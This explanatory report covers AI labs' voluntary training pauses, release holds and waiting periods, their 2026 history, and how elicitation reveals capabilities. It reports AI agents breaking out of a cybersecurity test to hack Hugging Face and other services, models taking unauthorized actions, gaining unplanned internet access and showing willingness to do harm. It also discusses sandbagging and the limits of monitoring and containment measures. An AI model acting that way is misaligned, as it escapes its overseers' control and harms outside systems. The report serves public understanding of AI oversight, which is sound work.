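# Voluntary pauses and slowdowns by AI labs: what they reveal about model capabilities, and when they hold

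## What does it mean for an AI lab to pause or slow down?

An AI lab pauses when it temporarily stops a stated activity, such as training a new model, selling one, or letting its staff work with one. It slows down when it continues all of these but gains capability more slowly. Both terms usually concern frontier models, which are models at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. Only a few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

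In 2026 people in the field also began to use the term "pacing". Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, use it to mean controlling when the developers in a country, or in the world, reach a given level of capability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), uses it more loosely in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", but that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm this. So a lab can "pace", or even "pause", while most of its work continues. To judge what the lab has given up, readers need to know which stage of a model's development or use it has stopped.

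### From first experiments to release

Before training a new model, a lab's staff test new algorithms and data mixtures on small models and keep what works. This work is capabilities research if it aims to make models more capable, rather than safer or better understood. It requires compute, the computing power used to train, test and run models, so one way to slow down is to cap the compute that goes to capabilities research. As an example of a government rule, Lifland and colleagues suggested requiring a company to spend at least 70% of its compute on answering customers' requests and at least 25% on safety research. That would leave at most 5% for everything else, including training new models. The company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from its safety share, so that auditors would not have to argue over which projects count as safety research. Under such a cap,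 the company would still serve its customers, and capabilities research would continue with much less compute, or pause entirely if the customers' share rose to 100%.

Pretraining comes next and is usually the largest stage. The model learns to predict what comes next in a vast collection of text and other data. Researchers track its progress with the pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts. The loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. Perplexity expresses the same quantity as a number of options. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure as someone guessing among eight equally likely continuations.

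The most obvious way to slow down at this point is to postpone the run. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Smaller research projects are continuing, according to Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*. During such a delay, a lab can still sell its existing models and train them further, and the postponed run can use whatever its researchers discover in the meantime. A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would now spend the time on their later training, as it would have done anyway, a question that can't be answered from the announcement alone.

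After pretraining, a model can continue a text but is not yet very good at carrying out tasks. In reinforcement learning, the lab gives it tasks, such as repairing a program or finding a fact, and rewards it for doing them well. The model often acts as an agent during this training, taking many steps on its own with tools such as a web search or a command line. It works inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep its actions from affecting the outside world. OpenAI noted in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that models in development may not yet have completed their safety training. A training run can therefore cause harm well before the model is sold.

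A lab can stop a training run that is already under way. OpenAI did this in September 2026, after an agent got past the limits on its network access. It stopped training, evaluation and any use of the newest models with tools, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in 北京商报 (Beijing Business Today). ChatGPT and the interface for outside developers kept working. Unlike a lab that never starts a run, a lab that stops one has to decide whether to keep the half-trained model for study, resume its training later or abandon it. OpenAI said that it would not restart the run and would begin a new one.

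OpenAI also argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that a lab should have structured safety documentation before it continues any reinforcement learning on a frontier model. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, meaning a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power rely on safety cases, but OpenAI concedes that safety cases for AI cannot yet be as rigorous.

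During and after training, labs run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. The results depend heavily on elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. The same model may fail a task on a plain request and succeed once testers give it better instructions, suitable software, fifty attempts instead of one, or some extra training on similar problems. A low score can mean that the model is weak, that the test is weak, or that the model held back. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, calls this last case sandbagging and offers the choice of finding an elicitation method that overcomes it or assuming a cautious upper bound on what the model can do.

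Labs seldom want to delay evaluation, since they often delay other work to make time for it. OpenAI's September stop is an awkward case because the company halted evaluations of its newest models along with their training, temporarily giving up part of the study that a pause could have allowed.

### Using a model before anyone can buy it

Labs use new models for their own coding and research, often before releasing them to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats this internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external deployment. It matters because of recursive self-improvement (RSI), the use of AI models to build more capable AI models, which then do the same. Amodei describes RSI as a spectrum, in a passage quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). At the mild end, models write code for filtering training data,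 which they have done for years. At the far end, which Amodei calls "full RSI", a model builds its successor with no human intervention or understanding, and the successor does the same. OpenAI's framework quantifies a point near the far end, where progress stays five times as fast as in 2024 for several months.

A waiting period targets this loop by barring a lab, for a fixed time after training, from using the new model to make later models more capable. Lotz reported that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, as an experiment, for each model that "advances the frontier". Amodei wants lawmakers to require perhaps 60 to 90 days, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Lifland and colleagues floated nine months. During the wait, staff can still test the new model, use it for safety research, and continue building its successor with the help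 of older models. The rule therefore depends on distinguishing safety work from capabilities work, which is not always easy. A lab can also restrict internal use more broadly, as Anthropic did with one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

A release hold delays only the last step, release to the public. The lab has a finished model but withholds it, perhaps because its filters against misuse are not ready. Meanwhile, the lab can use the model to write code, design experiments or produce training data for the next one. It can also use for research the compute that customers would have used. A hold can protect the public from criminals who would misuse the model, but on its own it does little to slow capability gains inside the lab, and it may widen the gap between what the lab has and what outsiders know about.

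The press sometimes confuses these measures. Anthropic's six-week delay in 2026 applied to the pretraining of a model that did not yet exist. The company had separately paused the general release of new frontier models, with no fixed end date, until its filters improved. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported instead that the company was pausing the release of its latest model and had gained six weeks to improve that model's safeguards. Not every halt concerns safety. OpenAI stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 plan in September 2026 because it was short of computing capacity, as Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

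### Alone or together, and on what condition

The delays described so far are unilateral, meaning that one lab acts regardless of what its rivals do. In a coordinated pause, several labs agree to stop or slow down together so that none falls behind. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised that possibility with staff in September 2026, according to Siddiqui. Amodei's plan has three steps, starting with a unilateral one and ending with a global one. First, Anthropic admits embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab with access close to an employee's. Next, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei warned that some forms of agreement between companies are legally difficult and will need government support. Embedding evaluators is the step that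 labs could arrange by themselves, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have begun. The research organization METR works inside Anthropic, CyberScoop reported, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists METR among its assessors.

A lab can also make a conditional commitment to pause. This has the form "if a model can do X, we will not proceed until Y is in place", where X is a capability threshold, a stated level of ability. OpenAI's framework has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" in an area such as biology or cybersecurity needs strong safeguards before release. If a model reaches "Critical", the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would be adequate. In cybersecurity, a model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

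Promises like this depend on someone judging whether the condition holds, which takes time. In early August 2026, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model and paused work on it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. The company concluded that the model met the threshold only after further evaluations, as it announced on September 1 in *Path to Astra*.

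An unconditional pause does not depend on a test result. Anthropic's delay was close to one, because the company chose the date without waiting for a result, although Amodei said the delay would last longer if safety work lagged in January. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This much larger condition has no threshold or test attached, so it is hard to say what would meet it.

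People who favor slowing down disagree about which kind of slowdown is better. Amodei prefers rules that block a model until its safeguards are ready, because he thinks they reward companies for building safer technology. Lifland's group would rather cap research compute, which doesn't require anyone to determine whether a given model is safe. They doubt that the science of risk assessment is good enough to do that.

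### How free is a voluntary pause?

A pause is voluntary if no law or official order compels it, but labs choose some voluntary pauses more freely than others. Anthropic chose its training delay relatively freely. Amodei said that neither a security incident nor a credible fear of one prompted it. But the company was under pressure. Nolan reported that more than 100 protesters had gathered at its headquarters that month to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, and that a coalition of critics had just declared the company unsafe. Anthropic had also just sold shares to the public, and they rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement.

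OpenAI had less freedom to choose when it slowed down in August. The company said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it did so because its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and Astra might be approaching the Critical threshold. Senator Bernie Sanders was threatening action in the Senate at the time, according to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms*. A lab in that position may pause out of conviction, to head off a law, or to look careful to a future court, and outsiders can rarely tell which. Mowshowitz (2026) similarly argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a commentary critical of Anthropic, that companies are sometimes forced into both good and bad choices in ways that are not obvious.

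Voluntary and compulsory measures can overlap. OpenAI distinguishes internal practices that go beyond the law from those that meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union, but the same safety test can serve both purposes. Whether a pause was voluntary matters for predicting a lab's behavior, because a pause made under threat is weak evidence of what the lab would do once the threat had passed.

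### What the time is for

Labs and their critics give three purposes for delay. One is to give society time to deliberate. Amodei argues that the public must have a say in how people use AI, and that deliberation takes longer than the present pace allows. Holding back a release may serve this purpose badly, since people cannot easily debate a model they do not know exists.

A lab can also use a pause to repair safeguards and security. Anthropic wants to improve its filters against misuse and make its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) harder to steal. Nolan reported that it has moved dozens of technical staff to such work and is moving more than 100 others. Much of this work depends more on engineers than on any particular model, so a lab can do it while a training run is on hold.

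The third purpose, and the main concern here, is to study existing models. When activists called for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought the idea made little sense, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively. Amodei compared studying them for alignment risks to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Amodei now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. That is much longer than any lab has yet paused. Researchers would also need to be able to keep running the models, with enough compute and staff to study them, while work on stronger ones is on hold.

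## What have AI labs paused so far, and what came of it?

Labs have held back AI models since at least 2019. Until 2026, this nearly always meant delaying the release of a finished model, sometimes for most of a year, while research continued. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also began pausing training for days or weeks at a time, usually because a model had done something it shouldn't have. These pauses have led to a lot of security work, but it is less clear how much anyone has learned from them about what the models can do.

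### Finished models held back, 2019 to 2023

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fluent paragraphs on almost any subject, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It first published a version with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), then larger versions in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. OpenAI's research continued during these nine months, and partners at four outside institutions studied the larger versions before their public release.

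*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's own report on the episode by Irene Solaiman and colleagues, shows that the delay produced useful findings. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found GPT-2's writing. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next size down scored 6.72, so releasing the largest version seemed unlikely to add much danger. A detector that OpenAI trained caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But by then, two researchers from Brown University had published their own copy of the full-size model, built with about $50,000 of cloud computing. Holding back a model protects the public only until someone else builds an equivalent, which took about six months for GPT-2.

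OpenAI held GPT-4 for around seven months, from the end of its training in August 2022 to its release in March 2023. The *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) reports that more than 50 outside experts looked for dangerous behavior during that time. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. The testers found GPT-4 ineffective at this in preliminary experiments, but they could not train it further for the task and did not have the final version. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse more requests, and reported that it answered requests for forbidden content 82% less often than GPT-3.5.

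While OpenAI was still holding GPT-4 back, its partner Microsoft put a version of the model into the Bing search engine in February 2023, and users soon posted hostile and erratic replies from it. OpenAI had also asked expert forecasters what would keep the release from speeding up the race between labs. They said that a further six-month delay and quieter publicity would help. OpenAI published that forecast in the system card on the day it released the model.

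Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not release it to the public until March 2023. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company said it had chosen to use the model for safety research first and had not wanted to speed up the field by showing what such a model could do. It released Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 therefore did much to end the hold. During the hold, Anthropic's researchers published a good deal about language models. For example, Ethan Perez and colleagues found in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022) that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back to them. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this work depended on keeping Claude private, since a lab can also study a model it sells.

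### The six-month pause that nobody took

On March 22, 2023, eight days after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signers asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. During the pause, the labs were to write shared safety rules with independent experts and make their existing systems more reliable and easier to understand. More than 30,000 people signed, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

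No lab announced a pause. Sam Altman told an audience at MIT that April that the letter lacked technical detail about where labs needed to stop. He also said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. His statement described the company's schedule without committing it to anything, and nobody outside OpenAI could check it. Musk announced his own lab, xAI, in July.

Over the following months, the labs adopted conditional commitments. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but dropped that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). When the labs began to pause training in the summer of 2026, OpenAI was acting under a written policy, while Anthropic had recently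 loosened its own.

### Six pauses in 2026

The pauses of 2026 overlapped, and both companies disclosed some of them late. The table lists them in the order they began, as far as the companies have dated them.

| Lab and dates | What stopped | What prompted it | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, by July 20 | Staff use of a model built for long tasks | Incidents while staff were using it | New tests and closer monitoring |
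| OpenAI, July to August 28 | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks; its largest run for longer | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Stronger isolation and monitoring |
| Anthropic, several weeks in the summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning; some cybersecurity evaluations | Unauthorized actions by its models | Stronger isolation and monitoring, with some training still on hold |
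| OpenAI, August 7 to September 3 | Parts of Astra's development, and its release | An evaluation result | The company's judgment that its safeguards were sufficient |
| OpenAI, September 20 to October 1 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model's unplanned internet access | Training without live internet access |
| Anthropic, November to January or later | Pretraining of its next model | No incident | Not yet over |

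Labs made four of the six pauses in response to an incident, and the other two before anything had gone wrong with the model they were holding back.

The earliest and smallest pause was at OpenAI. In July the company described how a new model, able to work for long periods, had got around restrictions while staff were using it. Each step could look acceptable even though the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI withdrew the model from staff, turned the incidents into new evaluations, began to monitor whole sequences of actions, and then put the model back into use. Few of the larger pauses since have had such a clear result.

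### OpenAI's two-week pause

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face and four other services, which the company did not name (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any job in which they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI says it restored a limited, more secure way of running code fairly quickly. Its staff then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one, allowing some to resume and sending others back for changes.

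The pause reported on August 18 was a separate step, in which OpenAI did no reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported that the company "would pause" this training, but OpenAI described it in the past tense, so people outside probably learned of the pause only once it was over. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued so researchers could see how the models behaved and whether the new safeguards worked. The company's largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28. At that point OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs, the reverse of ten days earlier, and it didn't explain why.

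Most changes during these weeks were to security. OpenAI separated risky jobs more strictly from each other and from the internet, and began testing those barriers with simulated attacks by its own models. It also extended its monitoring, which before July had concentrated on the work it considered most dangerous, mainly staff use of frontier models and large training runs, and had left out other jobs with tools. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the July attack. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. Because the extra computing is ongoing, over a year it may slow the company's research more than the two-week pause did.

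The new monitoring can also trigger further, much smaller pauses. If it raises a highest-priority alert, staff must stop the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described this as an automatic pause, but according to OpenAI's August statement, its safety, security and research teams make the decision.

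The best knowledge about the models came from investigating the attack, which did not require anyone to stop training. Nolan reported that OpenAI brought in outside groups, and that one of them, Redwood Research, described the behavior it saw as score-seeking, meaning that the agents were trying to do well on the test, not pursuing some longer scheme of their own. The two-week stop probably helped by freeing the engineers who would otherwise have been keeping the training runs going.

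### The Astra delay

Alongside the training pause, OpenAI delayed its Astra model for a different reason. After testing the model, the company could not rule out that it had Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI reached that conclusion on August 6 and announced it the next day. Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Axios reported that this might be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing progress on one of its own models over cybersecurity. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had volunteered its plans to the government.

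The delay stopped only some of the work on the model. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal activities that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. By August 18, some of Astra's training and evaluation met these requirements, but a significant number of jobs were still waiting. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, so that it could resume studying the model before it resumed making it more capable. This is one of the few cases in which a lab has said publicly which kind of research it prioritizes.

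The results OpenAI published on September 1 are the most detailed findings about a model to come out of any pause so far. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model's training data included material from the test, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, between June and August. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, with much less computation. It also found two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tried the model on a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found more unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. These results led OpenAI to rate Astra as Critical, its first model at that level.

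OpenAI also built a test from the evaluation in which the July attack had occurred. It took the hardest tasks, planted decoy targets around them, and checked whether a model would go after the decoys instead of solving the task. The test ran without the safeguards that customers' use would have. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoys in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did and still solved some of the tasks legitimately. Astra also refused 91.5% of a set of disguised requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are good results, and OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. But OpenAI had paid special attention in training to whether the model respected security restrictions, so the decoy result is evidence that training had largely removed one known problem, and much weaker evidence about problems nobody had thought to test for.

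OpenAI evaluates every major model before release and would presumably have run many of the same tests without the delay, but the delay changed when they happened relative to the launch. OpenAI took 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to a firm rating, which gave it time to add protections that matched the rating. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release on September 3, which ended the delay, with access to the most advanced cybersecurity functions limited at first to a small group of testers. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, described a requirement that outlasted the delay: Astra now had to pass an alignment evaluation before OpenAI's staff could use it more widely.

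OpenAI chose and ran the tests behind these findings, and published the results two days before it began selling the model. The capability results are easier to believe than the reassuring ones, because a company has little to gain, apart from some publicity, from overstating how well its product can attack computers.

### Anthropic's unannounced summer pause

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that days before OpenAI announced its slowdown on August 18, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough and that it had no need to slow down. On August 31, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused part of its training for several weeks after incidents, made public in July, in which its models had taken unauthorized actions. If the pause began when the incidents became public, some of this training was on hold, or had only just restarted, when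 Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down. Anthropic may have considered the pause a repair rather than a slowdown, but nobody outside the company could have known about it at the time.

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models, and briefly paused its own, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also paused reinforcement learning on those models in the riskier of the simulated environments where they practice tasks. Other training continued. By the end of August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but it was still paused in some environments pending a manual review or better monitoring. Anthropic told Axios that it had wanted time to deploy real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes.

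During the pause, Anthropic knew less about its unreleased models than it otherwise would have, because it had switched off the tests that measure their most dangerous skills. This was hard to avoid, since the tests themselves had become dangerous. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how Anthropic resumed its high-risk cybersecurity tests only after moving them into stronger isolation, and how it now has unreleased models search for weaknesses in that isolation so that staff can repair them.

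About 150 product engineers moved to teams for security, reliability and privacy. Nolan reports that the transfers began in April, some months before Anthropic disclosed the incidents. Researchers who normally worked on pretraining took on security tasks, and product teams stopped developing new features. Axios reported that each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before it could return to its old work. The transfers were the only one of the summer's measures whose end depended on each team meeting a stated standard, though the coverage does not make clear what the criteria were.

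Anthropic did publish something new about its models' behavior. It reported that its Mythos 5 model had shown "motivated reasoning". The model started out believing it was in a simulation and kept believing it even as evidence mounted that it was connected to the real internet. It was also willing to do harm to complete its task, Nolan wrote. This is useful to researchers because it suggests that a model's good behavior in a test may depend partly on what it believes about the test, which makes many other results harder to interpret. But like OpenAI's best findings, it came from reviewing an incident, which Anthropic could have done without pausing its training runs.

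Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the two summer pauses were a good first step, but that he wanted slowdowns people could predict and verify, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also thought the labs had still not built serious controls to prevent such incidents, which was supposed to be the point of the extra time. OpenAI had another incident within three weeks.

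### OpenAI's halt in September

On September 9, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief of global affairs, promised that the company would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, "as we have done before". OpenAI then halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

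The public heard about the halt on Friday, September 25, the same day OpenAI said it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* placed the decision to halt a few hours after that disclosure. By the dates OpenAI later gave, the halt had begun five days earlier, so that Friday's bad publicity can't have caused it. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again as AI developed.

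This stop went further than the one in August, when OpenAI kept smaller training runs and evaluations going and used them to check its safeguards. This time evaluations stopped too, so there was little chance to study the newest models. Losing the half-finished run may well have delayed the company by more than the eleven days the halt lasted. The guidelines for safety cases that OpenAI published during the halt contain little about what any model can do.

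The halt led to stricter training rules, which OpenAI set out in November. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test whether the containment holds. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before it is released to the public. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. A central system can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

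The 35 seconds and the 30 minutes that staff had in August measure different things. Staff had 30 minutes to decide whether an alert was real, whereas the 35 seconds begin once a person or program has given the order. An agent can still run for as long as it goes unnoticed. The process is faster where the monitoring now stops jobs without waiting for a person.

OpenAI dates the end of the halt to October 1, but the public learned only on October 23 that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, as reported in KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. For about three weeks, even people who followed the matter closely may have believed that the company's frontier training was still stopped. Counting the five days before the first announcement, the public was wrong about whether training was halted for longer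 than the eleven days the halt lasted.

### Anthropic's delay without an incident

After the summer pauses, Roon, a pseudonymous commentator on AI, wrote on X that labs should slow down "proactively" next time, before they lost control of anything (reported in Nolan's article). Amodei used the same word in November to describe Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining its next model. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei wrote that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. It therefore moved the run from November to January. No accident prompted the delay, and this is the main case so far of a lab postponing training for safety work it had planned in advance.

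Rojas (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that existing Claude models stayed on sale. The company also had the money for a late start. It went public on November 19 in the largest initial public offering on record, raising $81 billion, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei nevertheless called six weeks "very substantial", because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Forecasters in Lifland's group expect the pause to delay dangerous capabilities by a matter of days.

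Alongside the delay, Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (the running of trained models) to safety and security work, Rojas reports. It has also placed an open-ended hold on general releases and set a 14-day waiting period for new models, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026).

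The transfer of staff may matter more than the six-week delay. Most of the people Anthropic moved earlier in the year had been building products, so their absence mainly held up new features. This time it is moving people from the teams that make models more capable. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post similarly argued that this was more than a delay because the company was also diverting researchers. The effect depends on how long they stay away, and Anthropic could reverse the transfer without anyone outside noticing.

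Fourteen days is short compared with what labs have needed. OpenAI took 25 days to determine whether Astra had reached one threshold in one field, even while giving the question its full attention. A lab can begin testing before training ends, so the two periods are not strictly comparable, but a lab in a similar position could easily finish its wait before it knew what its model could do.

The delay has produced no published findings about any model so far, which is unsurprising in its first weeks. Its stated aims were to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Protecting the weights is purely a security task and could succeed without teaching anyone what Claude can do. Improving alignment should require closer study of existing models, since researchers have nothing else to practice on. Anthropic said in its assessment of its models' cybersecurity incidents that it was setting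 up a regular process for publishing what it learns about how its models behave, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. It could publish the results of that study there.

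## What can a lab learn about an existing model with more time?

How much Anthropic's training delay teaches anyone about Claude depends on how the time is used. According to Amodei, supporters of a pause have always faced the question "what would you do with the extra time?" Amodei's own answer is that studying today's models is worthwhile in a way that studying those of 2023 was not.

The claim about 2023 is only partly right. The outside testers who found GPT-4 ineffective at copying itself would probably have learned little else from several more months of testing. But some research on early models stayed useful. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers measured models' tendency to repeat a user's opinions back to them, and labs were still trying to train it out years later. Researchers in 2023 were also finding new abilities in models that labs had already finished training. A pause that year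 would have given them plenty to study, though less of it would have concerned models acting against their makers' wishes, which is what Amodei has in mind.

The claim about current models is harder to test. Amodei's argument depends on today's models resembling future dangerous models closely enough for the lessons to carry over, and nobody can check that until the dangerous models exist. If studying the models of 2023 was like experimenting on bacteria, people in 2029 may say the same about studying the models of 2026. Lifland doubts that the extra year or two Amodei hopes for would be enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because researchers are not that close to knowing how to align a superintelligent AI.

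Both sides are mainly arguing about what a model tends to do. There is much more evidence about what labs can learn about its capabilities with more time.

### Why a lab doesn't know what it has built

When pretraining ends, a lab knows its model's loss precisely but can't tell from it whether the model can break a cipher or plan a burglary. A dangerous skill may affect predictions on only a tiny part of the text and so barely change the average loss. The lab also has no list of the model's skills, because nobody programmed them in. In an earlier essay, Amodei called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology." Staff therefore find out what a model can do by giving it tasks, and what they find depends on how they test it.

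*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure how much a model improves through techniques applied after its main training, such as showing it worked examples or connecting it to a search engine. These techniques improve scores on different tests, so the researchers made them comparable by converting each improvement into a "compute-equivalent gain". If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with a technique, and would have needed a larger amount, C′, to reach that score without it, the gain is C′/C.

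Toolformer, for example, was a fairly small model, with 6.7 billion parameters, trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. On those tests, learning to use tools therefore helped more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have, and the extra training used about 0.1% as much compute as the original training.

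Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. The gains were also often narrow. Learning to use a calculator, for example, doesn't make a model a better writer. Even so, a model that looks harmless in some area when its training ends may later perform there like one trained with five or twenty times the compute. Davidson and colleagues suggested that labs allow for this with a safety buffer, adding protections before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous. With extra time, a lab can also look for the improvements itself before its customers or a thief find them.

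### Getting a model to show what it can do

The easiest method is to change the prompt, the instructions a model receives. On ordinary problems this matters less than it used to. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) compared three generations of models on 100 problems. The best prompt added 7 points to the oldest model's score, 9 to the next and only 2 to the newest, which already scored 97% on a plain request and so had little room to improve. An elaborate prompt that had helped the two older models worked no better than a plain request on the newest.

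On very hard problems, a few words from the user can still determine whether a model succeeds. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how a researcher asked the company's Mythos Preview model to improve on the best known attacks on AES, the world's most widely used cipher. The targets were the weakened versions that experts study, which have fewer than the full cipher's ten rounds of scrambling. At first the model gave up, writing that there was nothing easy to find. The researcher replied that "the models tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". The model then rewrote its own working instructions to look for new ideas. After a few more similar messages and three days of work, it found a way to attack a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster than before. The full cipher remains safe. If the researcher had accepted the first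 answer, Anthropic would have concluded that its model couldn't do this.

Testers can also change the scaffold, the program around a model that gives it tools and organizes its work. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compares three scaffolds with five models on everyday tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. In the simplest scaffold, the model alternated between thinking and acting. In another, it wrote a complete plan first, and in the most elaborate, it took turns as planner, worker and reviewer. On the harder tasks, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 varied by 28 percentage points depending on the scaffold. Counting runs spoiled by a software fault as failures, instead of excluding them, reduced the difference to 14 points. GPT-5.5's accuracy varied by only 6 points.

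Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold, but the results contradicted this. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the scaffold's effect, because the simplest scaffold also had different tools. This hardly matters for a lab that wants to know what its model can do, since testers also choose the tools and can choose badly.

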